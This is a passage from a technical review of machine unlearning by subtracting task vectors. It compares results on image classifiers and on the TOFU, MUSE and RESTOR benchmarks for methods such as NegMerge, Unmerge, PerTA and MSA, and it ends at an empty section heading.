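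Averaged over 240 combinations of source model, target model and task, λ = 0.5 lowered accuracy on the target task by 23.0 points. Accuracy on the control tasks fell by 1.7 points on ImageNet and 1.0 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Raising λ to 1 lowered target accuracy by another 12.2 points, but ImageNet accuracy fell by a further 5.0 and CIFAR-100 accuracy by a further 3.5. Beyond that, target and control accuracy fell in parallel. When Park and Cho continued to near-complete erasure, control accuracy fell by 25 points over the last eight points of forgetting, or about three points for each point forgotten, compared with less than a tenth of a point at λ = 0.5.

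A likely reason is that a classifier's answer changes only when the right class loses its lead over the others. A small shift changes few answers on the control task, where the leads are large. By the end of the sweep, the target images that the model still gets right are those with the largest leads, and a shift strong enough to change those answers changes many others too. The same reasoning should apply to ordinary negation, but the sweep does not establish how much control-task accuracy it loses, because Park and Cho report ordinary negation only at λ = 1.

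In that single setting, where source and target were the same model, ordinary negation lowered accuracy on the target task by 30.1 points. It also lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on ImageNet, but by 13.4 on CIFAR-100. Park and Cho's own edit lowered it more on ImageNet (4.2 points) than on CIFAR-100 (2.7). Ordinary negation seems almost harmless if judged by ImageNet alone, so the 2022 experiments may have underestimated its side effects. This is not a direct check of those experiments, since Park and Cho used low-rank fine-tuning, fixed λ in advance and ran everything with one random seed.

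### Comparison with a retrained model

Kim and colleagues also tested negation on a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The forget set was a random 10% of the training images, and they could compare the classifier with a retrained one.

The retrained model classified 94.8% of the forget images correctly because it had learned what cats and lorries look like from the other images. Plain negation scored almost the same, at 94.9%. But it classified only 91.5% of new test images correctly, compared with 94.3% for the retrained model, and 98.4% of the retain set instead of 100%. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore have been a slight general loss of ability.

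NegMerge scored 96.6% on the forget images, further from the target, but it did less damage elsewhere. It differed from the retrained model by an average of 1.07 points across the three accuracies and a membership inference score, compared with 1.62 for plain negation. The average gap was 4.19 points for a relabelling method that made the model forget almost nothing, leaving it correct on 99.98% of the forget images.

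*Unmerge* tests plain negation on whole groups of classes, using the larger ResNet-50. On CIFAR-100, the forget set was every training image from five related classes (trees, aquatic mammals or vehicles). On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it was every image from ten classes of dogs and cats or ten classes of arthropods. The researchers used the reinforced-model edit, with five more passes over the forget set, and tuned the coefficient against the retrained model.

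The table gives results for classifiers that started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 figures are averages over the three groups, and the Unmerge rows are for the best variant of the paper's method.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, retrained | 0% | 99.98% | 80.52% |
| CIFAR-100, plain negation | 2.27% | 95.10% | 72.81% |
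| CIFAR-100, Unmerge | 0.11% | 99.80% | 79.31% |
| TinyImageNet dogs and cats, retrained | 0% | 99.98% | 74.46% |
| TinyImageNet dogs and cats, plain negation | 0.26% | 89.70% | 62.57% |
| TinyImageNet dogs and cats, Unmerge | 0.04% | 99.94% | 73.58% |

Plain negation brought accuracy on the forget set close to the retrained model's zero, but it lowered test accuracy by about 8 points on CIFAR-100 and 12 on TinyImageNet. It was less reliable when the classifier had been trained from random weights, leaving 14.8% accuracy on the vehicles and 23.2% on the arthropods. NegMerge hardly helped in this test, with 3.43% accuracy on the CIFAR-100 forget set and 73.52% on the test images. However, the researchers gave it only three vectors, far fewer than Kim and colleagues used.

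These results qualify one prediction from the theory. The original model already classified nearly all the tree images correctly, so more training on them should have produced a weak vector that needed a large coefficient. Yet on the groups other than trees, the best coefficients were below 1. A plausible explanation is that training on images from only five classes pushes the model towards those five answers whatever the image shows, and subtracting the vector pushes it away from them. If so, much of the forgetting may be suppression of those answers.

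### Avoiding the directions that other data uses

*Unmerge* attributes the collateral damage to overlap between the fine-tuned vector and the directions that the retain data uses. Its own method constructs a vector that avoids them. The method runs the forget and retain images through the original model and records the inputs to each layer. From these it extracts a small number of forget directions, along which the forget inputs mainly vary or differ from the retain inputs, and a similar set of retain directions. Then it looks for a vector τ_F, confined to the forget directions, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

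‖(τ_m − τ_F)P_F‖² + ρ‖τ_F P_R‖² + γ‖τ_F‖²

Here τ_m is the whole change that training made to the layer, ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and P_F and P_R keep only the part of a vector along the forget and retain directions, respectively. The first term favours a τ_F that captures what training did along the forget directions. The second penalises any effect along the retain directions, and the third penalises the size of τ_F. Because τ_F uses only a few directions, it is a low-rank matrix.

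The exact solution multiplies the change training made along each forget direction by 1/(1 + γ + ρc²), where c measures that direction's overlap with the retain directions, from 0 to 1. The researchers used γ = 0.5 and ρ = 5 for the pretrained classifiers on CIFAR-100. With these values, the exact solution would keep 67% of the change along a direction with no overlap and 15% along one with complete overlap. The experiments stop the fitting early, so their edits follow this formula only approximately.

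The paper also proves a bound on the damage. In any one layer, the average squared change in output on retain inputs is at most

λ²(μ₁‖τ_F P_R‖² + μ₂‖τ_F‖²)

where μ₁ is the average squared size of the retain inputs along their strongest direction, and μ₂ is the same quantity for the strongest direction that P_R leaves out. The bound holds for any subtracted vector, including the one in plain negation, where nothing keeps the first term small. It grows with the square of λ. But it covers each layer separately and does not track how an edit to an early layer alters the inputs to later ones. A companion bound limits how strongly the remaining weight change responds to forget inputs, which is not the same as closeness to the retrained model.

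An experiment on the tree classes supports the overlap explanation. The researchers combine the three accuracy gaps into a single score that equals 1 when the edited model matches the retrained one. With both penalties removed, the score of the variant that did best on pretrained classifiers fell from 0.99 to 0.48, even with λ retuned. Restoring only the retain penalty raised it to 0.98. The comparison with plain negation is uneven, however, because Unmerge needs the retain images and plain negation needs only the forget set. Plain negation was also faster, taking 4 seconds on CIFAR-100, half the time of the fastest Unmerge variant.

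### What remains inside the classifier

*Unmerge* also examines the classifier's features, the numbers it computes just before the final layer. A retrained model has never learned the forgotten classes, so its features for images from those classes tend to mix with its features for other images. In a model that still represents trees as a distinct category, the two groups stay apart. The researchers measured the distance between the groups in each edited model and reported its relative gap from the distance in the retrained model, so a gap of 0 means the two distances are equal.

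For trees, with a pretrained start, the gap rose from 0.22 before any edit to 0.67 after plain negation, so subtraction had moved the features further from the retrained model's. The researchers caution that this case left almost no room for improvement, because the pretrained features were already close to the retrained model's. On TinyImageNet, the gap after plain negation from a pretrained start was 0.53, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for the unedited models. These results are not evidence that plain negation reliably brings the features close to those of a model that never saw the data.

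Even a gap of zero would not prove that the classes had been forgotten. As the paper points out, the measure compares distributions and does not test decodability, which is whether someone could still identify the forgotten classes from the features, for instance by training a new final layer.

Across nine membership inference attacks on the tree images, plain negation's average gap from the retrained model was 0.073, about the same as for the variants of Unmerge. On the dogs and cats, it was 0.261, compared with 0.009 to 0.020 for Unmerge. Part of that difference probably comes from damage to performance on the retain set, which also increases the privacy gap measured with these attacks.

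### Forgetting trees and forgetting particular pictures of trees

These class-level tests all remove every training image of the chosen classes. *Unmerge* also tests two requests to forget particular images, with poor results on both. It does not report results for plain negation on either request, but its findings are relevant to any method that subtracts what the forget images have in common.

In one test, the forget set was a random half of the tree images, and the other half stayed in the retain set. A model retrained from the pretrained start scored 74.2% on the forgotten half and 100% on the half it had trained on. The variant of Unmerge that had done best on whole classes scored 67.1% on both halves. On new pictures of trees, it scored 48.4%, compared with 74.8% for the retrained model. The edit had made the model worse at recognizing trees in general, because the two halves are random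 samples of the same set of images and no direction separates them. This barely showed in the overall retain accuracy, since the affected images were only 2.6% of the retain set.

The other test drew 2,500 images at random from all 100 classes. The retrained model still classified 84.6% of them correctly, so there was little to forget beyond what the original model had memorised about each picture. Unmerge found no separable subspace, meaning no set of directions involved in classifying these images but not the rest. Accuracy on the forget and retain sets fell together at every coefficient, and lowering forget-set accuracy to the retrained model's 84.6% also lowered retain-set accuracy by 13 points. Kim and colleagues found small general losses after plain negation on CIFAR-10, which fit the same pattern.

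A developer can detect this problem before editing. The paper computes a separability score, which is the share of the forget images' variation that the forget directions capture, multiplied by one minus those directions' overlap with the retain directions. The score was 0.17 for both the whole tree group and the half-set of trees, and 0.07 for the random images. A high score therefore indicates that the images share a concept that subtraction can act on, but not that the request was to remove that concept.

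### From a class to a record or a book

Low accuracy on a class is weak evidence that the model's knowledge of it has been removed, because a class corresponds to a fixed answer, which is unusually easy to suppress. An engineer could bring accuracy on trees to zero by deleting the tree labels from the final layer, which would not harm the other classes and would leave intact everything the model had learned about how trees look. The image experiments are better evidence about side effects, since a loss of accuracy on the retained classes is real damage whatever has happened to the forgotten ones.

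Deleting a personal record is more like forgetting one of the random images than forgetting a class, because many similar records usually stay in the retain set. A model retrained without the record would handle it much as it handles any new record. Unlearning therefore has to remove the trace of that particular record. The experiments on single images suggest that subtraction would either leave this trace in place or weaken the model on similar records too. They do not prove this for language models, which may memorise an unusual name or number much more distinctly than a classifier memorises a photograph.

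Forgetting a book falls between forgetting a whole class and forgetting random images. A book's characters, places and turns of phrase recur over hundreds of pages, which gives a task vector shared patterns to capture. But the retain set may contain sequels, reviews and quotations, as well as the same ordinary language. The right score after forgetting is also harder to know. For a whole class it is zero, and for random images it is close to the accuracy on new images, which a developer can measure. For a book it depends on how much can be learned about it from the remaining texts, which is difficult to estimate without retraining.

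## Experiments on private records

Testing the deletion of personal records requires a model retrained without those records. Making one is almost impossible for real people, because nobody can find every mention of a person in a training corpus of trillions of words. The TOFU benchmark avoids this problem by using fictional people.

### Two hundred invented authors

For *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 imaginary authors. They gave it each author's attributes in advance, such as birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' professions. An early version made without these instructions contained mostly authors born in the 1970s, and their book titles often used words like "echoes" and "shadows".

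As in MUSE, researchers make the original and retrained models by fine-tuning. They train the original on all 4,000 pairs and the retrained model on all but the forget set, which covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). TOFU also includes questions about real authors and world facts, to show how far any damage spreads. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

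Maini and colleagues designed TOFU to imitate the case of a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article, since they expect deletion requests to concern people who appear rarely in the training data. The imitation is imperfect. A real person's details may be scattered across news reports, forum posts and other people's biographies, and a developer may not find them all, whereas TOFU's forget set contains all the training text about each forgotten author. The profiles also come at the end of training, in tidy question-and-answer form. On the other hand, they all follow one template, so the retained authors resemble the forgotten ones much more closely than random web pages would, which makes it harder to forget one group without harming the model's knowledge of the other.

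### How TOFU measures forgetting

A model can stop giving the right answer and still find it more probable than the alternatives. To detect this, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio for each question, using a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same style:

truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers / probability of the paraphrased right answer

The ratio is the average probability of the wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the right answer, with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. The test uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning makes the exact training wording unusually probable. If the wrong answers have an average probability of 0.1 and the paraphrase has 0.4, the ratio is 0.25. The ratio will usually be higher for a model that was not trained on text about the author, because that model has less basis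 for giving the right answer a higher probability.

Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set match the retrained model's. It is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of ratios. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. It is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 when the models clearly differ. Cai and colleagues report its logarithm, and their values are consistent with base 10, in which a score of −2 means a p-value of 0.01.

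This measure depends heavily on the number of questions, which is 40 for the 1% task and 400 for the 10% task. A largest gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.40 with 40 questions and about 0.0000002 with 400. A good score on the 1% task is therefore weak evidence of a match, and a much worse score on the 10% task doesn't necessarily mean that the unlearning was much worse.

TOFU's utility score is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: the probability of the right answer, the ROUGE overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and a rescaled truth ratio, each measured on the retained authors, the real authors and the world facts. Because the mean is harmonic, a single very low number can drag the score down. For example, eight scores of 0.6 and one of 0.001 give a utility below 0.01.

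Cai and colleagues add a measure of memorisation called extraction strength. It is higher when the model can reproduce the rest of an answer exactly from a shorter opening. If the model needs the first 30% of an answer to do this, its extraction strength on that answer is 0.7.

### Scaling each entry of the vector

Plain negation makes the model forget the target authors in TOFU but also harms performance on the retained ones. To find out why, Cai and colleagues compared each of the 30 largest entries of the negated vector in the 1% task with the gradient of the loss on the retain set. For most of them, the edit pushed the weight in the direction that raises this loss. Thirty entries are a tiny sample of about a billion, but they are the ones the edit changes most. The result also fits the theory for overlapping data. Fine-tuning on two authors probably teaches the model how to answer any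 question in TOFU's format, and subtraction removes that ability along with the facts.

Cai and colleagues considered a smaller coefficient, but they found that the relation between the vector and the retain-set gradient varied from weight to weight. Their method, PerTA (per-parameter task arithmetic), therefore multiplies each entry of the vector by its own factor:

w = |g_f| / (|g_f| + |g_r|)

Here g_f is the gradient of the loss on the forget set with respect to that weight, and g_r is the gradient on the retain set. A second version uses g_f² and g_r² instead. Both versions compute the gradients once, on the base model, and add a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.

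In the earlier example, a weight of 0.50 has an entry of 0.03 in the task vector, and plain negation lowers the weight to 0.47. If g_f is 0.6 and g_r is 0.2, the factor is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so PerTA subtracts 0.0225 and leaves 0.4775. With squared gradients, the factor is 0.36/0.40 = 0.9, and the weight becomes 0.473. If the two gradients are swapped, the factor is 0.25 without squaring and 0.1 with it, and the weight ends at 0.4925 or 0.497 respectively. Squaring pushes the factors towards 0 and 1, which separates the weights to edit more sharply from the weights to protect. When the two gradients are equal in size, both versions subtract half of the entry.

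Cai and colleagues diagnosed a problem of direction, but the factor uses only the size of each gradient, so it does not fully address the problem. A large g_r shrinks an entry even when subtracting all of it would lower the loss on the retain set. The gradient g_r is also an average over the retain set, so opposing gradients from different retained authors can cancel, making a weight look unimportant when it matters to many of them.

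Unlike plain negation, PerTA needs retain-set data, but estimating the gradients from a fifth of the samples gave results comparable to using all of them.

### PerTA's results on TOFU

The table shows the 10% task with Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small language model from Meta. Forget quality is given as a logarithm.

| Model | Forget quality | Utility | Extraction strength, forget set | Extraction strength, retain set |
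|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −21.41 | 0.599 | 0.706 | 0.737 |
| Retrained | 0 | 0.591 | 0.059 | 0.746 |
| Plain negation, λ = 1 | −12.51 | 0.451 | 0.046 | 0.114 |
| Plain negation, λ = 0.5 | −2.76 | 0.548 | 0.082 | 0.309 |
| PerTA, gradients | −1.11 | 0.542 | 0.071 | 0.266 |
| PerTA, squared gradients | −1.69 | 0.548 | 0.077 | 0.295 |
| NPO | −10.24 | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.035 |
| NPO with retain-set training | −4.48 | 0.423 | 0.093 | 0.151 |

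Plain negation at full strength removes too much. Extraction strength on the forget set drops below the retrained model's, and on the retained authors it falls from 0.737 to 0.114. The damage is mostly limited to what the model learned in fine-tuning, since answers about real authors and world facts stay largely intact. This is encouraging for general ability, but much less so for a developer who has to delete one customer's record and keep everyone else's.

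PerTA with plain gradients comes much closer to the retrained model. Its score of −1.11 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, so the usual 5% threshold would not separate the two models. The p-value for plain negation is less than one in a trillion. But PerTA keeps only about a third of the original extraction strength on the retained authors. The utility score only partly reflects this loss because it also includes real authors and world facts.

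Much of PerTA's advantage seems to come from subtracting less. Halving the coefficient of plain negation, which uses no gradients or retain set, raises forget quality from −12.51 to −2.76. It also gives slightly better utility and performance on the retained authors than PerTA with plain gradients. The 5% task shows the same pattern. On the 1% task, however, halving the coefficient lowers forget quality from −0.39 to −1.45, compared with −0.29 for PerTA. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a well-chosen constant gives reasonable results, but object that the outcome is highly sensitive to the choice. This favors PerTA, since a developer without a retrained model has no reliable way to find the best constant. But their main comparison exaggerates what the individual factors contribute, because it fixes the coefficient λ at 1, even though tuning it has been part of the method since 2022.

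Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) report in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* that utility also fell under NPO, from 0.76 to 0.11 on the 5% task. They attribute the drop to NPO treating every word in an answer as something to forget, including words like "the" and "was". Plain negation has the same weakness, because the forget-only model learns those words along with the facts.

Results on larger models were mixed. With the 3-billion-weight Llama on the 10% task, PerTA with plain gradients kept an extraction strength of 0.432 on the retained authors, compared with 0.150 for plain negation and 0.899 for the retrained model. With an 8-billion-weight Llama on the 5% task, PerTA kept 0.882, but its forget quality was only −4.53 (a p-value of about 0.00003), meaning its answers were still clearly distinguishable from the retrained model's. PerTA still scored better on this model than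 the training-based methods. Cai and colleagues report no plain negation result for it.

The task-vector arithmetic takes about a hundredth of a second. On the 10% task with the smallest model, fine-tuning the forget-only model took 4.8 minutes, and computing PerTA's gradients took another 2.0 minutes. NPO with retain-set training took 23 minutes.

### Measuring the vector from an earlier checkpoint

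Developers usually save checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights, at intervals during training. In *Model State Arithmetic for Machine Unlearning*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) compute the task vector from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the forget set, then subtract a multiple of that vector from the final model. When the checkpoint is the base model, this is the forget-only edit with a tuned coefficient.

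The method, MSA, has an optional second part. The developer also fine-tunes the checkpoint on a sample of the retain set as large as the forget set, and adds a multiple of the resulting change:

θ_new = θ_original − λτ_forget + βτ_retain

With the second vector, MSA goes beyond plain negation by adding back some of the retained knowledge rather than only limiting damage to it.

On the 10% TOFU task, with the same small Llama model that Cai and colleagues used, adding this second vector raised forget quality, given here as an ordinary p-value, from 0.00000046 with subtraction alone to 0.47. NPO scored about the same as subtraction alone. On the 1% task, subtraction alone reached 0.58 and the full method 0.77, but that task's 40 questions are too few to reliably separate good methods from mediocre ones.

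Rezaei and colleagues tuned each method's settings on forget quality, which a real developer could not measure. Even with this advantage, their tuned negation scored far worse than the half-strength negation of Cai and colleagues, which had a p-value of about 0.002 on the same task. Rezaei and colleagues trained for 5 passes over the forget set and Cai and colleagues for 20, which may account for part of the gap. Scores for negation on TOFU are hard to interpret without such details.

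The choice of checkpoint also matters. When Rezaei and colleagues measured the vectors from the final model, which had already learned the forget set, forget quality fell to 0.00000099. Their utility score fell from 0.47 to 0.26, though it leaves out the retained authors and so is not comparable with PerTA's. These results support the argument that a vector measured from a model already trained on the text mostly records leftovers.

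In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2026) tested the method on larger models. They also tested the reinforced-model edit, which is plain subtraction of a vector measured from the original model. They introduced new measures because word overlap can be misleading. In one example, the true profile describes an author as a writer of French literature. The retrained model, which was trained without the profile, answers magical realism, and so does the unlearned model. The unlearned model has lost the fact, but its answer still scores 0.87 out of 1 for overlap with the true one because the rest of the sentence is the same.

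They instead asked GPT-4o whether each answer was closest to the true answer, the retrained model's answer or one of several false answers. In the table, "forgotten" is the share of questions about forgotten authors where GPT-4o did not pick the true answer, and "matched" is the share where it picked the retrained model's answer. "Kept" is the share of questions about retained authors where it picked either the true answer or the retrained model's answer.

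| 10% TOFU task | OLMo-2-7B: forgotten | Matched | Kept | Llama-3.1-8B: forgotten | Matched | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 14% | 94% | 3% | 2% | 100% |
| Retrained | 99% | 99% | 100% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| MSA, checkpoint just before TOFU | 84% | 42% | 82% | 82% | 46% | 91% |
| Reinforced-model negation | 53% | 26% | 82% | 80% | 27% | 51% |
| NPO | 71% | 30% | 76% | 75% | 38% | 83% |

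On OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reinforced-model negation left almost half of the facts in place. On Llama, it removed most of the facts but also ruined about half of the answers about retained authors. Failures like these are likely at any coefficient if the vector points partly in the wrong direction.

MSA matched the retrained model on fewer than half of the questions. That target is probably too strict, because the retrained model is guessing and a second one trained with a different random seed would presumably guess differently. The measure is still useful for identifying methods that forget in a conspicuous way. RMU, a training-based method, kept 99% of the answers about retained authors on Llama and forgot 86% of the target facts, but it matched the retrained model on only 12%. It often refused to answer questions about the forgotten authors, and Rezaei and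 colleagues point out that such refusals could reveal who was in the forget set.

A developer may not have a checkpoint from just before training on the forget set. With an OLMo checkpoint from about 100 billion tokens earlier, MSA did as well as with the nearest checkpoint. With one from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier, the model kept only 64% of the answers about retained authors, compared with 82% for the nearest. The researchers also tested a less artificial order of training, in which a small Llama model learned the TOFU profiles and then trained on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text. MSA still reached a forget quality of 0.70 with a checkpoint from before TOFU, compared with 0.0000000011 with one from just after it. This is some evidence that the method works even when the forget set does not come last, though 20 million tokens is very little text for pretraining.

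### Returning to earlier beliefs

After unlearning invented authors, a model should be unable to answer questions about them. RESTOR, an earlier benchmark by Rezaei and colleagues, tests whether unlearning can restore a model's original knowledge. A researcher fine-tunes a model on documents that contain false statements about well-known people and other entities, which makes its answers about them worse. The researcher then applies an unlearning method to remove the documents' influence and asks the model 1,051 factual questions. Only correct answers count, so a model that just doesn't answer questions about these people fails the test.

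| Accuracy on RESTOR | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the false documents | 64.80% | 49.76% |
| After the false documents | 44.31% | 37.60% |
| MSA, nearest checkpoint | 63.95% | 47.80% |
| MSA, most distant checkpoint | 59.40% | 45.67% |
| Reinforced-model negation | 44.50% | 38.47% |
| NPO | 48.45% | 34.73% |

Reinforced-model negation restored almost none of the lost accuracy, while Rezaei and colleagues recovered nearly all of it on Llama using the nearest checkpoint. The second result follows almost directly from the experiment's design, because the nearest checkpoint is the model before it was trained on the false documents, and it learned nothing else afterwards. If a developer repeats the same fine-tuning and subtracts the change, the weights return to that checkpoint, which the developer could have used instead.

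The distant checkpoints are a better test. For OLMo, the most distant one had trained on 500 billion tokens, compared with about 4 trillion for the model being repaired, and its vector still recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. In another useful case from the 2025 experiments, Rezaei and colleagues taught a small Llama model the TOFU profiles and then the false documents, and measured the vector from a checkpoint older than both. Accuracy on RESTOR rose from 32.14% to 46.08%, almost exactly the 46.18% the model scored before learning the false documents. Overlap with the correct answers about the TOFU authors, which the false documents had reduced from 0.80 to 0.40, rose to 0.62. They used no retain vector, so this is plain negation, and probably its best result on language models.

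False statements about famous people may be unusually easy to subtract. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that misinformation changes the weights in a very distinctive way, which would explain why old checkpoints worked better on RESTOR than on TOFU. The test also cannot establish that the true facts survived in the misinformed model. The edit subtracts the fine-tuned checkpoint and adds the untouched one, which may supply some of the restored knowledge.

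### Making exact deletion possible in advance

All these methods try to estimate what a set of records contributed to a model after training has mixed that contribution with everything else. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) avoid this mixing by fine-tuning the same pretrained model separately on each contributor's data, for example one person's messages, and adding the resulting task vectors together. To delete a contributor, they subtract that contributor's vector from the sum.

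Suppose three contributors' vectors have entries of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03 for some weight. The merged model's weight is then 0.04 above the pretrained value. Subtracting the third contributor's 0.03 leaves 0.01, exactly what merging the first two would have produced. This holds even if the contributors' data overlap, as the theory predicts for a model that is a sum of task vectors. The result is exactly the model that merging without the contributor would produce, but it is not the same as a model trained on everyone else's pooled data.

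The main drawback is that accuracy falls as more models are merged. A known remedy is to give each contributor a mask, which lists the entries of the merged vector to use when the model serves that contributor. Existing methods make the masks by comparing each contributor's model with the merged one. A single deletion changes the merged model, so every mask becomes out of date, and remaking them requires retraining every contributor's model.

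Kuo and colleagues' method, SIFT-Masks, makes each contributor's mask independent of the other contributors. Before training, the developer draws a random plus or minus sign for every weight, and all contributors share these signs. After each training step, the developer resets to zero any entry of a contributor's vector that doesn't match the sign drawn for that weight. If the signs are (+, −, +) and a step produces (0.02, 0.01, −0.03), the vector becomes (0.02, 0, 0). The mask is the list of nonzero entries. The developer can then delete a contributor by subtracting that contributor's vector and discarding their mask.

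Kuo and colleagues merged up to 2,500 models of 0.7 to 1.5 billion weights on datasets that included TOFU. They report accuracy 5% to 80% higher than with simple merging, and deletion with up to 250 times less compute than other merging methods. A mask takes 1/32 as much storage as a full model, so 2,500 masks take about as much space as 78 full models.

Before the first deletion request arrives, the developer must have divided the data by contributor and trained on each part separately. Since storing thousands of full-size vectors would be expensive, Kuo and colleagues keep only the sum and train a contributor's vector again when they need to subtract it. The second run must reproduce the first exactly, which requires the same random seeds, deterministic software and an identical computing environment. It also requires the contributor's data, so a developer who wants to be able to delete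 a person's influence must keep that person's records until the request comes.

The guarantee also covers only the data a person contributed. If two people mention the same home address, deleting one person's contribution leaves the other's mention in place. The method cannot remove anything the model learned in pretraining, since that knowledge never had a separate vector.

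## Experiments on copyrighted books and news

A request to forget a book is usually about its wording. Copyright generally protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas, so a model that can recite a chapter is a bigger legal problem than one that can only describe the ending. In *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) say that training on copyrighted text is arguably fair use, and that infringement is more likely when a model's output closely resembles a work it trained on. If they are right, suppressing that output could be enough. But they add that a court might order a developer to take the work out of the model, which sounds more like removal.

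### News articles and Harry Potter

The MUSE benchmark of Lee and colleagues tests separately whether a model has forgotten the wording of a text and the facts in it, using two collections. For the news collection, they randomly divided BBC articles from after August 2023 into a forget set of 0.8 million tokens, a retain set of 1.6 million, and further articles that no model in the experiment trained on. In the book collection, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels (1.1 million tokens), and the retain set is 0.5 million tokens from a fan-written encyclopedia about them. A developer who had to remove the novels would presumably still want the model to be able to discuss them.

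The news task is hard because the split is random, so the forget and retain articles share a style and a range of subjects. Forgetting random photographs is hard for a classifier for the same reason. The novels and the encyclopedia differ in style but share characters, places and events.

For the books, Lee and colleagues started from ICLM-7B, a language model whose pretraining data did not include the novels. After five passes of fine-tuning, it could continue passages almost word for word, scoring 99.8 out of 100. The original model for news scored 58.4. This difference helps test the theory, which predicts a weaker reinforced-model vector for text that the model has memorized more fully.

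To test factual knowledge, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions about excerpts from each collection and discarded any question whose answer did not appear word for word in its excerpt. One question is who will moderate a Twitter event with Ron DeSantis, and the expected answer is "tech entrepreneur David Sacks". The questions vary in quality, and another published example is which spell opens things, with "Portuguese" as the expected answer.

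### Almost no change

Lee and colleagues used the reinforced-model edit: they trained the original model on the forget set again and subtracted the change. In this table, "passages" and "questions" refer to the forget set, and "utility" is the score on questions about the retain set.

| Model | Passages | Questions | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
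| News, retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| News, negation | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8% | 55.8 |
| Books, original | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5% | 66.9 |
| Books, retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0% | 74.5 |
| Books, negation | 99.7 | 52.4 | −57.5% | 64.7 |

Negation barely changed the models. After the edit, the book model could still reproduce text from the novels, and the membership inference test distinguished the forget set from fresh text exactly as well as before. The only sign of forgetting was a 7-point drop on questions about the novels, less than a quarter of the drop needed to match the retrained model. This may be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for the original model (52.7 to 66.0) and the edited one (45.0 to 59.7) overlap. Comparing the two models' answers question by question would be a more sensitive test.

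Negation also kept the highest utility of the eight methods in the benchmark on both collections, but an edit that changes the model so little can easily preserve utility. A method that damages the model can also score well on a single measure. Plain gradient ascent had the best privacy score on the news articles, with a leakage of 5.2%, but it scored 0 on passages, questions and utility.

The text of the July 2024 version describes results quite different from those in the table. Its introduction says NPO and task vectors are "especially effective" at removing memorised wording and facts but sharply reduce utility. A later passage puts the loss of utility at 24.2% to 100% for all eight methods. In the table, negation's utility is 1.5% above the retrained model's on news and 13.1% below it on the books, and some other methods also lost less than 24.2%. The text may describe an earlier set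 of runs, but either way the introduction is misleading about how negation did.

The introduction also lists negation and NPO among the methods that struggle with large forget sets and repeated requests. Lee and colleagues tested this by enlarging the news forget set to 3.3 million tokens, and by having each method forget four sets of 0.8 million tokens in turn. Utility fell in both tests, but the reported results cover only gradient ascent, NPO and their variants, so they don't show whether negation has the same problem.

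### Too small a dose or too little in the vector

One possible explanation for the lack of effect is that Lee and colleagues subtracted too little. Another possibility is that the model had already learned the text when they measured the vector, so the vector contained little worth subtracting.

The paper's appendix lists a strength of 512, which is puzzling if it is the coefficient that multiplies the task vector. Each training step processed 65,536 tokens, so ten passes over the news articles took about 122 steps. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the optimiser moves a weight by at most about 0.00001 per step, so no weight could have moved much more than 0.0012 in total. Multiplied by 512, that becomes about 0.6. Even a weight that moved a twentieth as far would shift by 0.03, about the size of a typical weight in such a model. An edit that large should wreck the model. The reported scores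 are much easier to reconcile with a coefficient near 1, although an error in the code is also possible.

The rule for choosing the strength makes 512 even harder to explain, because it favours weak edits. Lee and colleagues stopped unlearning when utility fell below the retrained model's. The original model was only 0.2 points above that level on news, and it was already 7.6 points below it on the books.

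Another method in the benchmark helps to test whether the vector was empty. Who's Harry Potter, which Eldan and Russinovich introduced in 2023, uses the same reinforced model as negation but subtracts its predictions instead of its weights. Write p_original and p_reinforced for the probabilities that the two models give to a possible next token. The method replaces them with

p_new = p_original − α(p_reinforced − p_original)

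If the original model gives a token a probability of 0.60, the reinforced model gives it 0.65, and α is 4, the new value is 0.40. Tokens that became more likely after further training on the forget set therefore become less likely in the output.

On news, with α = 4, this lowered the score for continuing passages from 58.4 to 19.7 and the score for questions from 63.9 to 21.2. Utility also fell, from 55.2 to 28.3. On the books, with α = 256, the score for passages fell from 99.8 to 18.0, but the score for questions fell only from 59.4 to 55.7. The reinforced models evidently differed from the original ones in ways that reflected the wording of the forget set. The books may have needed a much larger α because a model that already reproduces the novels has little left to learn from them, but the evidence for this is weak because the choice of α also depended on utility.

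For small changes, subtracting a change in the weights should have roughly the same effect on the outputs as subtracting the resulting change in the outputs. If a strength of 4 worked on the news predictions, a strength of 1 in the weights would probably have had a smaller effect, and a moderately higher strength should have had a visible one. This suggests that the scores stayed the same mainly because the strength was too low. However, the loss of utility under Who's Harry Potter suggests that a higher strength would not have been selective.

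### A larger dose of a different vector

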